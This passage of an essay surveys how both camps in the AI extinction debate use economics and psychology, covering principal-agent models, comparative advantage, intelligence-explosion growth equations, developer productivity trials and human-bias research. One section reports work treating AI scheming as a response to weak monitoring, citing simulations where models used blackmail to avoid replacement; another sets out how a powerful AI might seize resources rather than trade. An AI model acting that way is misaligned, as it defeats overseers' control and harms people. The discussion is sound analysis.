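Hanson is right about the generic objection, but Carlier and Davidson also make a specific one. The standard models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, while in the accident scenario the principal does not. This weakens Hanson's claim about the burden of proof, because the lack of a known problem is little evidence of safety in a situation that the literature has rarely studied. It gives no reason to distrust the models where principals do know their agents' options.

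Christiano also relies on agency rents, because those rents would make AI systems rich. If the models are too brittle to show that rents will be small, they can't show that rents will be large enough to matter either. Carlier and Davidson accept this, so they hold both sides to the same standard on this point. They say that AI systems that earn little or no rent probably won't gain much influence, and they call for new models to estimate the amount.

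Economists and computer scientists have since built some of those models. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds that the agent's gain shrinks as the principal runs more tests, although testing can also increase it by making an expensive AI model worth hiring. But the agent in that study is the company that supplies the AI, so the company receives the gain. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) surveys other contract models for AI and adds a condition often assumed in those models: a contract gives an AI an incentive only if the AI's behavior responds to the contract.

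### The same theory as a reason for concern

People worried about AI have also welcomed ideas borrowed from principal-agent theory. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply the theory to *scheming*, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. They consider systems where a person or a supervising AI assigns tasks to other AI agents. The supervisor can't follow everything the agents see and do, and the agents may have conflicting goals.

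An agent that quietly works against its task poses a moral hazard problem, and one that behaves well until people trust and deploy it poses an adverse selection problem. In adverse selection, one party hides what it is like before the deal, as the seller of a bad used car does. Rauba and colleagues call scheming a rational response to imperfect monitoring, and recommend borrowing economists' remedies, such as audits, screening and better incentives.

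The theory doesn't establish that AI agents have conflicting goals, so Rauba and colleagues rely on experiments for that claim. These include simulations in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail when it was the only way to avoid replacement. Once one assumes a conflict and poor monitoring, the motive to deceive follows almost as directly as the disaster in Garrett's example. Rauba and colleagues also assume that AI agents maximize something, reasoning that developers train them to optimize an objective. But such training can produce an AI with inconsistent preferences, and the tests of language models described earlier found plenty of inconsistency. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear what a contract with a language model would be.

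A proponent who calls the models brittle when Hanson uses them can still accept this paper's claim that conflicting goals and hidden actions *can* give an agent a reason to deceive, because that claim holds in almost any version of the theory. The amount of harm varies between versions, so the models can't show whether scheming will be catastrophic or mild. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) avoids this problem because it cites principal-agent models only to show that agents who optimize a measurable stand-in may drift from what the principal wants. The remedies are more open to challenge, because audits and penalties work only if someone can enforce them, which Armstrong doubted.

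### How both sides gain from trade

The economist David Ricardo set out the idea of comparative advantage in 1817. Yudkowsky, who rejects its use as a reassurance about AI, gives a clear example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is faster at making both:

| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns |
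|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Without trade, Freedonia needs 18 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 8 hours to make 30 buns, or 26 hours in all. Sylvania needs 30 hours and 20 hours, or 50 in all. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, each country still gets 30 of both, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

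This works because Freedonia gives up the chance to make 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Sylvania therefore has a comparative advantage in hot dogs even though it makes them more slowly. Both countries benefit from trading at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, and Yudkowsky's example uses a price of 2.

The blogger Noah Smith applied comparative advantage to jobs in a 2024 post, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. The AI is the better doctor, but using the computing power for the appointment produces $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the AI should do the engineering and leave the appointment to the human. Smith argued that people could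 therefore keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at everything, though he did not claim this was certain.

### Wages, AI workers and seizure

*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) points out that the theory of comparative advantage leaves open how much people earn, how many jobs there are and who gets the gains.

Suppose Freedonia's workers are AI systems, numerous enough to make all the hot dogs and buns anyone wants. An AI system makes a hot dog in 0.6 hours and a Sylvanian makes one in an hour, so no one will pay a Sylvanian more per hour than 0.6 hours of AI work costs. A Sylvanian can therefore earn at most $30 an hour if AI work costs $50 an hour, and at most 60 cents if it costs $1.

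That alone isn't a disaster, because hot dogs also fall to 60 cents and an hour's work still buys one. But people are in trouble if they need something that cheap AI work doesn't make cheaper, such as land. If a Sylvanian's rent stays at $20 a day, even 24 hours of work at 60 cents an hour won't cover it.

Smith's argument therefore holds only if something limits the supply of AI without also limiting people. He suggests computing power, since people don't need it to do their jobs. But computers use energy and land, which people do need, and owners of AI might outbid everyone else for both. In his 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith called this the real economic danger and said governments should limit how much land and energy data centers can use.

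An Econlib article from May 2026 is more optimistic that computing power will stay scarce. It compares a spacing of 48 nanometers on today's chips with a smallest possible transistor gate of 0.34 nanometers, and concludes that chips can become only about 140 times denser. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and chips are laid out in two dimensions, so shrinking both dimensions by that factor would make chips about 20,000 times denser. The article's other argument, that demand for computing will grow as it gets cheaper, doesn't depend on this calculation.

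The standard warning is that horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things but still lost their jobs after cars arrived. Europe now has about 90% fewer horses than in 1890. Smith explains that the land and human labor needed to keep horses became more valuable for other purposes.

Yudkowsky uses horses to make a different point, that the stronger party may gain more by taking what the weaker one has than by trading for it. In the example, trade saves Freedonia one hour of work. If seizing Sylvania's land would save two hours after subtracting the work of fighting, a selfish Freedonia would seize it. Ricardo's result compares trade only with no contact. Yudkowsky notes that European settlers could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land could be worth more than the trade. He says the same could be true of sunlight. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in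 ten billion of the Sun's light, the same share as $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault doesn't give $77 to anyone who asks just because the share is tiny. An AI that could use the sunlight itself would likewise have no reason to leave it for people unless it cared about them or they could offer something worth more.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) identifies the assumption behind this disagreement more precisely. In Ricardo's model, both countries own themselves and can refuse to trade, so neither accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than it would be without trade. Horses could never refuse. A conqueror might still give the conquered the work they are comparatively best at, but the theory does not ensure that they benefit.

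### The economists' best reply

The most careful reply from economics, *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), concedes a great deal. It models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. If replicating an hour of someone's work requires 100 units of computing power, and each unit can produce 50 cents' worth of output, that person can earn at most $50 an hour, no matter how rich the economy becomes. Labor's share of income shrinks toward zero as computing power grows. If replicating all human work requires a million units, workers get at most half of all income when the economy has a million units of computing power, and at most 1% when it has 99 million.

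Even so, Restrepo proves that total wages don't fall below their level before AI, though particular workers may still lose. If a small part of the workforce moved to a zone without AI, it would produce exactly what it did before AI. In a competitive economy, moving workers can't raise total output, so what these workers produced outside the zone must be worth at least as much as what they would produce inside it. Since a competitive economy pays workers what they add to output, their wages outside the zone are at least as high as their wages before AI.

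This is a better argument than Smith's because it doesn't require AI to leave any particular job to people. But the zone also needs land and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if these are scarce. He expects AI to help expand their supply. He also shows that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and says people would be no worse off collectively because they own those resources. Someone who owns only their labor could be worse off, though, and everyone could be if AI systems took the resources. Restrepo's model doesn't include theft or war, so it is an answer to the fear that AI will make human work worthless, but not to Yudkowsky.

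*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the theory depends on simplifying assumptions that break down far from the situations it was designed for. In that general form, the objection would also rule out models that proponents like. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), for example, argues for describing AI self-improvement with curves that show the return on each investment in intelligence. Applying such curves to machines that redesign themselves also takes economics far from its usual subjects.

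Yudkowsky's objection to comparative advantage doesn't have this problem. It concerns the assumption that the stronger party can't simply take what it wants, and return curves don't depend on that. They depend on assumptions from the economics of growth about whether past returns are a guide to future ones. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asked each side to state which assumptions it thinks history has already refuted.

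Skeptics also have to accept the unwelcome parts of the models they borrow. Someone who cites Restrepo to show that wages will hold up should mention that, in the same model, labor's share of income falls to almost zero. That result is also sensitive to assumptions. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if physical work takes far more computing power to automate than mental work, people can keep doing physical work for a long time and keep a substantial share of income. They can do so indefinitely if the computing power needed is infinite or the supply of computing power stops growing.

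## Growth models and productivity experiments

Hanson used the theory of delegation against Christiano, but both camps draw on the economics of research, which studies how much work it takes to keep a technology improving. The field's best-known finding is that this amount keeps growing, which suggests that AI progress will slow down. But the equation economists use to express the finding also allows progress to speed up if AI systems do the research.

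### Ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by *research productivity*, the growth each researcher produces. Many growth models assume that research productivity is constant, which implies that a fixed number of researchers could sustain the same growth rate forever. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it fails almost everywhere.

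In the United States, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. It halves about every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. Keeping up with Moore's law, the doubling of chip density every two years or so, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in most of their data on crop yields, medical research and individual companies.

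Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as normal. Chips are now about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so doubling their density again is a far bigger step than the first doubling was, and it isn't surprising that it takes more people. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, and say "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that researchers still have valuable ideas but markets have become worse at turning them into productivity. That could explain some of the decline in research productivity for the whole economy, but not for chips, where density measures technical progress directly.

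### One equation, two readings

Let A be the level of a technology and S the research effort that goes into it. The growth rate of A is proportional to

S^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress gets as the technology advances.

If S is fixed, progress slows as A rises. With β = 1, for example, the growth rate halves every time the technology doubles.

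Now suppose that AI systems do the research, and that A measures how efficiently their software uses computing power. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of S makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Researchers call this a *software intelligence explosion* because it needs no additional chips.

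We can estimate r without knowing λ or β. If a technology grows at a steady rate, S^λ must be rising at the same rate as A^β, so r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. In Bloom and colleagues' data, US productivity grew by about 1.5% a year and research effort by 4% to 5%, so r is about 0.3. Chip density grew by 35% a year and research effort by about 7%, so r is about 5.

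Chip density, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, therefore has an r far above 1. A skeptic who cites the 18-fold increase in chip researchers should also mention how much faster density grew. A proponent who cites the r of 5 should mention that Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that r is lower if only labor can grow.

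Proponents have generally acknowledged the findings in this research that count against them. Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton and think an explosion is possible, cite Bloom's results and put diminishing returns first on their list of obstacles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a β of 3.1 for the US economy, or 2.4 if λ is 3/4, which makes r about 0.3 either way. With an r that low, growth would slow even if research effort kept pace with technology, so the paper's argument depends on AI making research effort grow much faster than technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses diminishing returns to correct the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

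### Estimates for software

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the proponents' case that software differs from the rest of the economy. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that language models double in efficiency about every six months, and conclude that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing. They note that skeptics had mostly pointed to hardware limits.

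The newest estimate is from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), which calculates r for the efficiency of *running* language models and compares it with earlier estimates. The estimates below for vision and for training language models are by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and those for the economy and for chips come from the calculations above. The ranges are 90% or 95% intervals.

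| Technology | r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.3 | not given |
| Computer chips | 5 | not given |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, efficiency of training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, efficiency of running | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the ranges for software include 1, so they are compatible with both acceleration and slowdown.

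Chan and colleagues calculate how fast an explosion would be, using Ho and Whitfill's average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A would raise the growth rate by 31%, and progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which seems inconsistent with Chan and colleagues' own warning that researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and r were unchanged, the same method would give about two years.

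The estimate also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show that the effect of including it depends on how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. If they can do so easily, an explosion still requires only that r be above 1. If they can't, it requires ideas to get easier to find, in which case human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. In the intermediate case, r has to be multiplied by labor's share of the research input, so if that share is one third, an r of 1.89 falls to 0.63.

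Ho and Whitfill made this correction themselves, using a rough guess of one third, and all of their estimates fell below 1. Chan and colleagues use the uncorrected estimates without mentioning the correction. This is a mild case of selective import, because they say they are ignoring computing power for simplicity and report elsewhere that it could rule out an explosion.

A bottleneck could also allow a very large speedup. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that, under one version of the economists' formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster before acceleration stopped.

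Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They assume that r is about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They calculate that, for the feedback to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025 when engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, but even if it were right, the feedback was too weak. They think the gain per point is rising, though, so they don't rule out an explosion soon.

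Tadepalli adds a second condition. As well as becoming more efficient, AI must take over the remaining human research tasks fast enough, because extra copies of an AI help only with tasks it can do. Tadepalli estimates the return on progress in taking over tasks at 3.45, well above the required 1, though the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out computing power for training and experiments.

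The result also depends on the assumed growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli gets 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86 (both in logarithmic units per year). Staff growth of 0.86 means that staff numbers multiply by about 2.4 each year, while Cunningham and colleagues assume that they triple, a growth rate of about 1.10. Using their figure would give 0.84, and the same efficiency data would then imply a slowdown.

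### Acemoglu's forecast

Using the growth equation requires evidence about how much AI helps people work, and each camp has had results it could welcome. The best-known low estimate is from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a paper by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on the economy by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average saving on each.

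AI could in principle do tasks that make up almost a fifth of US wages, and Acemoglu assumes that about a quarter of those will be worth handing to AI within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Experiments had found savings of about 14%, so total factor productivity (output beyond what extra labor and capital explain) should rise by at most 0.66% over the decade.

That is 0.66% in total, or about 0.06% a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a critical post about an early draft, had to spell this out, and added that about 0.7 percentage points *per year* would be plausible. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI*, written for MIT's business school, compared the forecast with much higher ones, including Goldman Sachs' prediction that AI would raise global GDP by 7% over ten years. Acemoglu presented the figure to a wider audience in Fortune (2024) and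 admitted that it was uncertain.

Skeptics welcome the forecast because a technology that adds so little to productivity doesn't sound like one that could overpower humanity. But the calculation assumes that AI will keep helping about as much as it did in the early experiments. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with those Anthropic published in January 2026. Both cover about a fifth of wages, but the experiments behind Acemoglu's forecast found that AI made tasks 1.2 to 1.6 times faster, while Anthropic's data on conversations with its own model, Claude, suggested 9 to 12 times. Anthropic also didn't apply Acemoglu's assumption that only a quarter of the tasks are worth handing over to AI. It estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjustments.

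Anthropic's figure also has a weakness, since people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, and Anthropic sells Claude. The experiments Acemoglu used avoid this problem, but they date from 2022 and 2023, so citing them as evidence about the AI of late 2026 also requires assuming that their results carry over.

Acemoglu has largely kept his view. In a June interview with Fortune (2026), he said that huge productivity gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence, and that he doubted it was near, partly because current models can't make non-obvious connections across fields. That argument looks much weaker now that an OpenAI model has solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which it had done by October. His low forecast also assumes that very capable AI won't arrive within the decade, so it is circular for skeptics to cite it as evidence that such AI won't arrive.

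### The paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024 an MIT doctoral student posted a paper that was welcome to anyone who expected AI to speed up science. It described a company with more than 1,000 researchers that had introduced an AI tool for discovering materials. According to The Decoder, the paper reported that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

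The paper hadn't been through peer review, but it spread quickly. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists *The Economist*, *The Wall Street Journal*, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service among those that cited it. According to *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI's productivity benefits*, Acemoglu and his MIT colleague David Autor both praised it, and Autor told *The Wall Street Journal* that he was "floored."

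MIT's statement *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025) says the university has no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. MIT asked for the paper's withdrawal. Acemoglu and Autor, whom the student had thanked in a footnote, said they had become concerned over time and had alerted the university, which began a confidential review in February. They made their doubts public because the paper was affecting projections of what AI would do for science. The Decoder, which had covered the original findings, also reported MIT's statement.

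Acemoglu praised the finding of a big boost to research even though it went against his own forecast of small gains from AI, so simple bias doesn't explain his response. He may have been generous because the author was a student in his own department, and one case is weak evidence of how he judges findings in general. The organizations on Stanford's list don't belong to either camp in the extinction debate, so their mistake is evidence that people trusted a striking result too quickly, but not that proponents did so more than others.

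### METR's developer trial

In July 2025, the research group METR published a trial with a result that skeptics could welcome. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterward still thought it had.

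The slowdown result came from experienced developers working on code they knew well, with tools from early 2025. That August, METR (2025) said that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers," which it suspected might not be true more widely.

METR began a larger experiment with newer tools the same month and reported the results in February (METR 2026). Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% *less* time on tasks with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for recruits, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

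METR didn't treat these figures as a reversal. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it called the new data an unreliable signal because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for an experiment, and some withheld tasks they expected AI to help with a lot. Both would make AI look less useful than it was. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but said the data were only very weak evidence of how much.

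Others handled the update with mixed success. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns that people were wrongly sharing the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* is by a blogger who had only just come across the February update, although the original result had been "all over the place." *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* is a reanalysis that arrives at a 20% speedup, but it says plainly that its assumptions lean toward high speedups and that the number isn't a best guess.

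METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers, who said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. The survey, published in May, also asked about March 2025, when the developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI. Respondents put the figure for that month at 1.3. The groups did different work, and value isn't the same as speed, so both results could be right. But the trial is a good reason to distrust self-reports, and METR's own staff, who knew about it, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

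The 2025 trial is still useful as a record of its time. Cunningham and colleagues cite it to show that AI's benefit to engineers in early 2025 wasn't clearly above zero, and they measure later progress from there. If they had started from the full 19% slowdown, their estimate of 9% per index point would rise to about 10%, still short of the 15% needed for a self-sustaining acceleration.

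## Psychology used as evidence and as a diagnosis of opponents

Economic models of AI research leave open how much a smarter mind could achieve, and both camps look for the answer in research on human minds. They also use psychology to explain why the other side believes what it does. Research on human bias is evidence only about the people arguing, unlike research on how humans became powerful, which may be evidence about AI.

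### Cultural learning

Skeptics use research on cultural learning to argue that a better brain doesn't bring power by itself. In 2017 François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion." In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes Chollet as saying that human intelligence lies mostly in civilization rather than in the brain, and that the environment is the current bottleneck. On this view, a machine with a superb brain would hit the same bottleneck.

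The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the best-known scientific case for a similar view of humans in *The Secret of Our Success*. He argues that people are nearly helpless alone and owe their success to "collective brains," groups that learn from one another over generations.

His most famous example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia around 12,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had no bone tools, fishhooks, nets, spear-throwers or boomerangs, although mainlanders used all of these, according to *Model 9*, a tutorial on the theory. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, blamed the size of the population and not the ability of its members. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Learners typically fall short by an amount α, but their results vary with a spread β, so a few do better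 than their teacher. With N learners, average skill z changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

In a large group, someone will probably surpass the old master, and the next generation copies that person. This happens too rarely in a small group, so skill declines. If α is seven times β, for example, skill holds steady in a group of about 616 people, grows in larger groups and shrinks in smaller ones.

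Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticized the model and the example. They pointed out that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that the link with population size disappears if nobody seeks out the best performer. They also argued that bone points are the only artifact Tasmanians are known to have given up. Bone points, made by breaking a long bone and grinding the end, are easier to make than the seaworthy bark canoes that Tasmanians built afterward. They found eight studies that had tested population size alongside another explanation, such as environmental risk, and six of those studies found no effect of population size.

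Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If people copy the best performer only a fraction p of the time, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. This slows change but leaves the critical group size the same unless p is zero. The reply answers the mathematical objection well, though other influences could easily swamp the effect when p is tiny.

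Henrich and colleagues' answer on the evidence is more mixed. They note that laboratory experiments have reproduced the effect, and that a census is the wrong measure if neighboring groups share knowledge. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd found simpler marine technology on islands with small populations. But Henrich and colleagues' list of studies that found no effect includes a study of 45 food-producing societies that Vaesen and colleagues had counted as support for the theory. Henrich and colleagues also postponed the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper and wrote that "little hinges on this single example," although the "Tasmanian effect" is named after it.

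The argument continued in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (Read and Andersson, 2019), which concluded that all the data on hunter-gatherer tools count against Henrich's model, and that complex culture probably produces dense populations rather than the reverse.

A skeptic who cites Tasmania as established fact therefore hides an ongoing dispute. Chollet's summary avoids this mistake because it relies on the broader claim that people depend on inherited knowledge, which Henrich's critics don't deny.

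Applying Henrich's model to AI is a bigger problem for skeptics. AI systems can copy each other's skills exactly, which would bring α close to zero, and a company can run many of them. In the model, both changes speed up progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Henrich has a segment on whether AI will be superhuman at cultural learning. But the model supports proponents less than they might hope. With α still at seven times β, going from 5,000 learners to a million makes progress only about 3.5 times faster, because progress depends on the logarithm of N. Identical copies would also tend to make identical attempts, and without variation no learner outdoes the teacher.

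The source field also treats brainpower as relevant. In a model by Fogarty et al. (2017), a population whose cognitive capacity is low for its size accumulates culture slowly and ends up with less of it. Individual ability and group size both matter in this model, so a skeptic who borrows only the finding about group size is borrowing selectively.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower, and Yudkowsky replied that this is how a human looks to a chimpanzee. The comparison can't show whether brains or culture explain the difference, since humans have both bigger brains and far more culture than chimpanzees. His next example compares the civilization of 2017 with that of 1517, to which modern technology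 would look like magic. This example favors Chollet, because human brains barely changed in those five centuries.

### General intelligence

Proponents can cite research on IQ to argue that modest differences in ability have large effects. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, begun in the United States in the 1970s, has followed people who scored in roughly the top 1% on tests at about age 13. Even within that group, higher scorers went on to earn more doctorates and patents. Chollet used IQ to argue the opposite, pointing out that most people with exceptional scores lead ordinary lives. Both claims can be true, because a high score can multiply a person's chance of a rare achievement without making that achievement likely.

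In a forum thread about Chollet's essay, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a commenter doubted that IQ was comparable to measures of AI performance. The commenter argued that social class and motivation affect what people achieve, but either don't apply to computers or would count as part of their intelligence, and thought the gap between humans and animals was a better guide. This is a fair challenge to Chollet's assumption that findings about human IQ transfer to AI. But anyone who accepts it should also stop using the careers of gifted children to predict what smarter machines will do, even if they welcome that evidence.

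Nearly all psychologists agree that scores on different mental tests correlate, but they disagree about why. Some think a single underlying ability, *g*, causes the correlations. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that the same pattern could arise without *g* if separate abilities help each other grow during childhood. Under that account, improving one ability in a finished AI system needn't improve the others.

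Measurement is also a problem. In *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, Chiang writes that the idea of an intelligence explosion assumes, among other things, that a single number can usefully capture intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless minds can be ranked on one line. Even a ranking isn't enough. Someone with an IQ of 130 has outscored about 98% of people, but the score doesn't measure how much more capable they are than someone at 100, so "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on this scale. People who model growth avoid this problem by measuring something else, such as how efficiently software uses computing power, but they then need a separate argument that efficiency brings power.

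People on both sides who borrow these findings tend to leave out the disputes about them. In his summary, Chollet flatly denies that general intelligence exists and doesn't mention a century of research on the correlations. Alexander, who used *g* to argue against Pinker, reported the animal studies as unanimous.

### Diagnoses of complacency and alarm

In the other use of psychology, people explain a belief by a bias instead of answering it. Proponents have an influential source for this in Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), which he wrote for a book on global catastrophes. Among the experiments he describes are:

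- *Scope neglect.* Researchers asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.
- *The planning fallacy.* Psychology students took 55 days on average to finish their theses. This was 22 days longer than they had predicted, and 7 days longer than their forecasts for the case where everything went wrong.
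- *The bystander effect.* When smoke seeped into a room, 75% of people who were alone reported it. In groups of three, someone reported it only 38% of the time. If each of the three had acted as readily as a person alone, someone would have reported it about 98% of the time.

Yudkowsky suggests that the bystander effect may help explain why so few people act on extinction risk, since people who see others staying calm may stay calm too.

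Scope neglect and the bystander effect explain why people fail to act on a risk better than they explain why people don't believe in it. Someone who agrees that AI might kill everyone, but cares no more than if it might kill a thousand people, is neglecting scope. That doesn't describe a skeptic who thinks the danger is negligible, and the bird experiment on scope neglect gives no reason to think the skeptic has the probability wrong.

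Skeptics also offer psychological explanations for their opponents' views. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found diagnoses from both sides. Six speakers said that complacency or denial was delaying safety work, because there has been no catastrophe to learn from and researchers avoid unsettling conclusions. On the other side, two speakers blamed fear of AI on a century of robot fiction and on people's habit of treating robots as human. One blamed the status anxiety of prominent male scientists, who are used to being the smartest person in the room. Another compared talk of doom to a new religion. The investor Marc Andreessen similarly called arguments for extinction risk religious speculation, saying that nobody can test them.

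Six diagnoses of opponents appear among 106 pessimistic conclusions about extinction and four among 87 optimistic ones, so neither camp clearly diagnoses the other more often. Koçak and colleagues don't judge whether any of the arguments is sound.

Often the two camps can use the same finding:

| Finding | To explain complacency | To explain alarm |
|---|---|---|
| People judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind | Nobody remembers a human extinction | Rare dangers that fill the news seem common |
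| Fiction shapes expectations | In films, someone saves the world | In films, the robots rebel |
| Added detail makes a story more convincing | Elaborate reassurances | Elaborate disaster scenarios |
| People assume that other minds resemble theirs | A brilliant AI would be too wise to harm us | A brilliant AI would want to dominate us |
| Projects take longer than planned | Safety research will be late | Dangerous AI will be late |

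Yudkowsky himself gives both versions in the fiction and detail rows. Several podcast guests argued that a truly intelligent system would be ethical, which a proponent could call anthropomorphism. Pinker makes that charge in the other direction, against doomsday scenarios. Yudkowsky draws neither conclusion in the last row, but either would take little further argument from the thesis experiment.

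His treatment of the first row is less balanced. He reports that people greatly overestimate rare causes of death, and that their errors closely track newspaper coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. This finding is unwelcome for a proponent, especially now that AI extinction is front-page news. But he bases his conclusion about extinction on other research, on people who refuse flood insurance because they have never seen a big flood. He infers that people may underestimate extinction because it has never happened. Later he lists about ten reasons more people aren't acting on such risks, but offers no matching list of reasons some people might worry too much.

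Elsewhere, Yudkowsky holds his own side to the same standard. He admits that he once put a 90% chance on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, and calls that estimate gibberish. He refuses to discuss research on overconfidence without first warning readers not to use it only against opponents. He also says that critics should refute an opponent's factual errors before discussing the opponent's psychology.

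### How the cited effects have held up

Yudkowsky assured readers that researchers had already tried the obvious variations on these experiments and found the results robust. He wrote this before psychologists began repeating famous studies on a large scale, and those replications have had mixed success.

Anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward an irrelevant number, replicated very well. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated a set of psychology experiments with 36 samples and more than 6,000 participants, and the anchoring effects were larger than in the original research.

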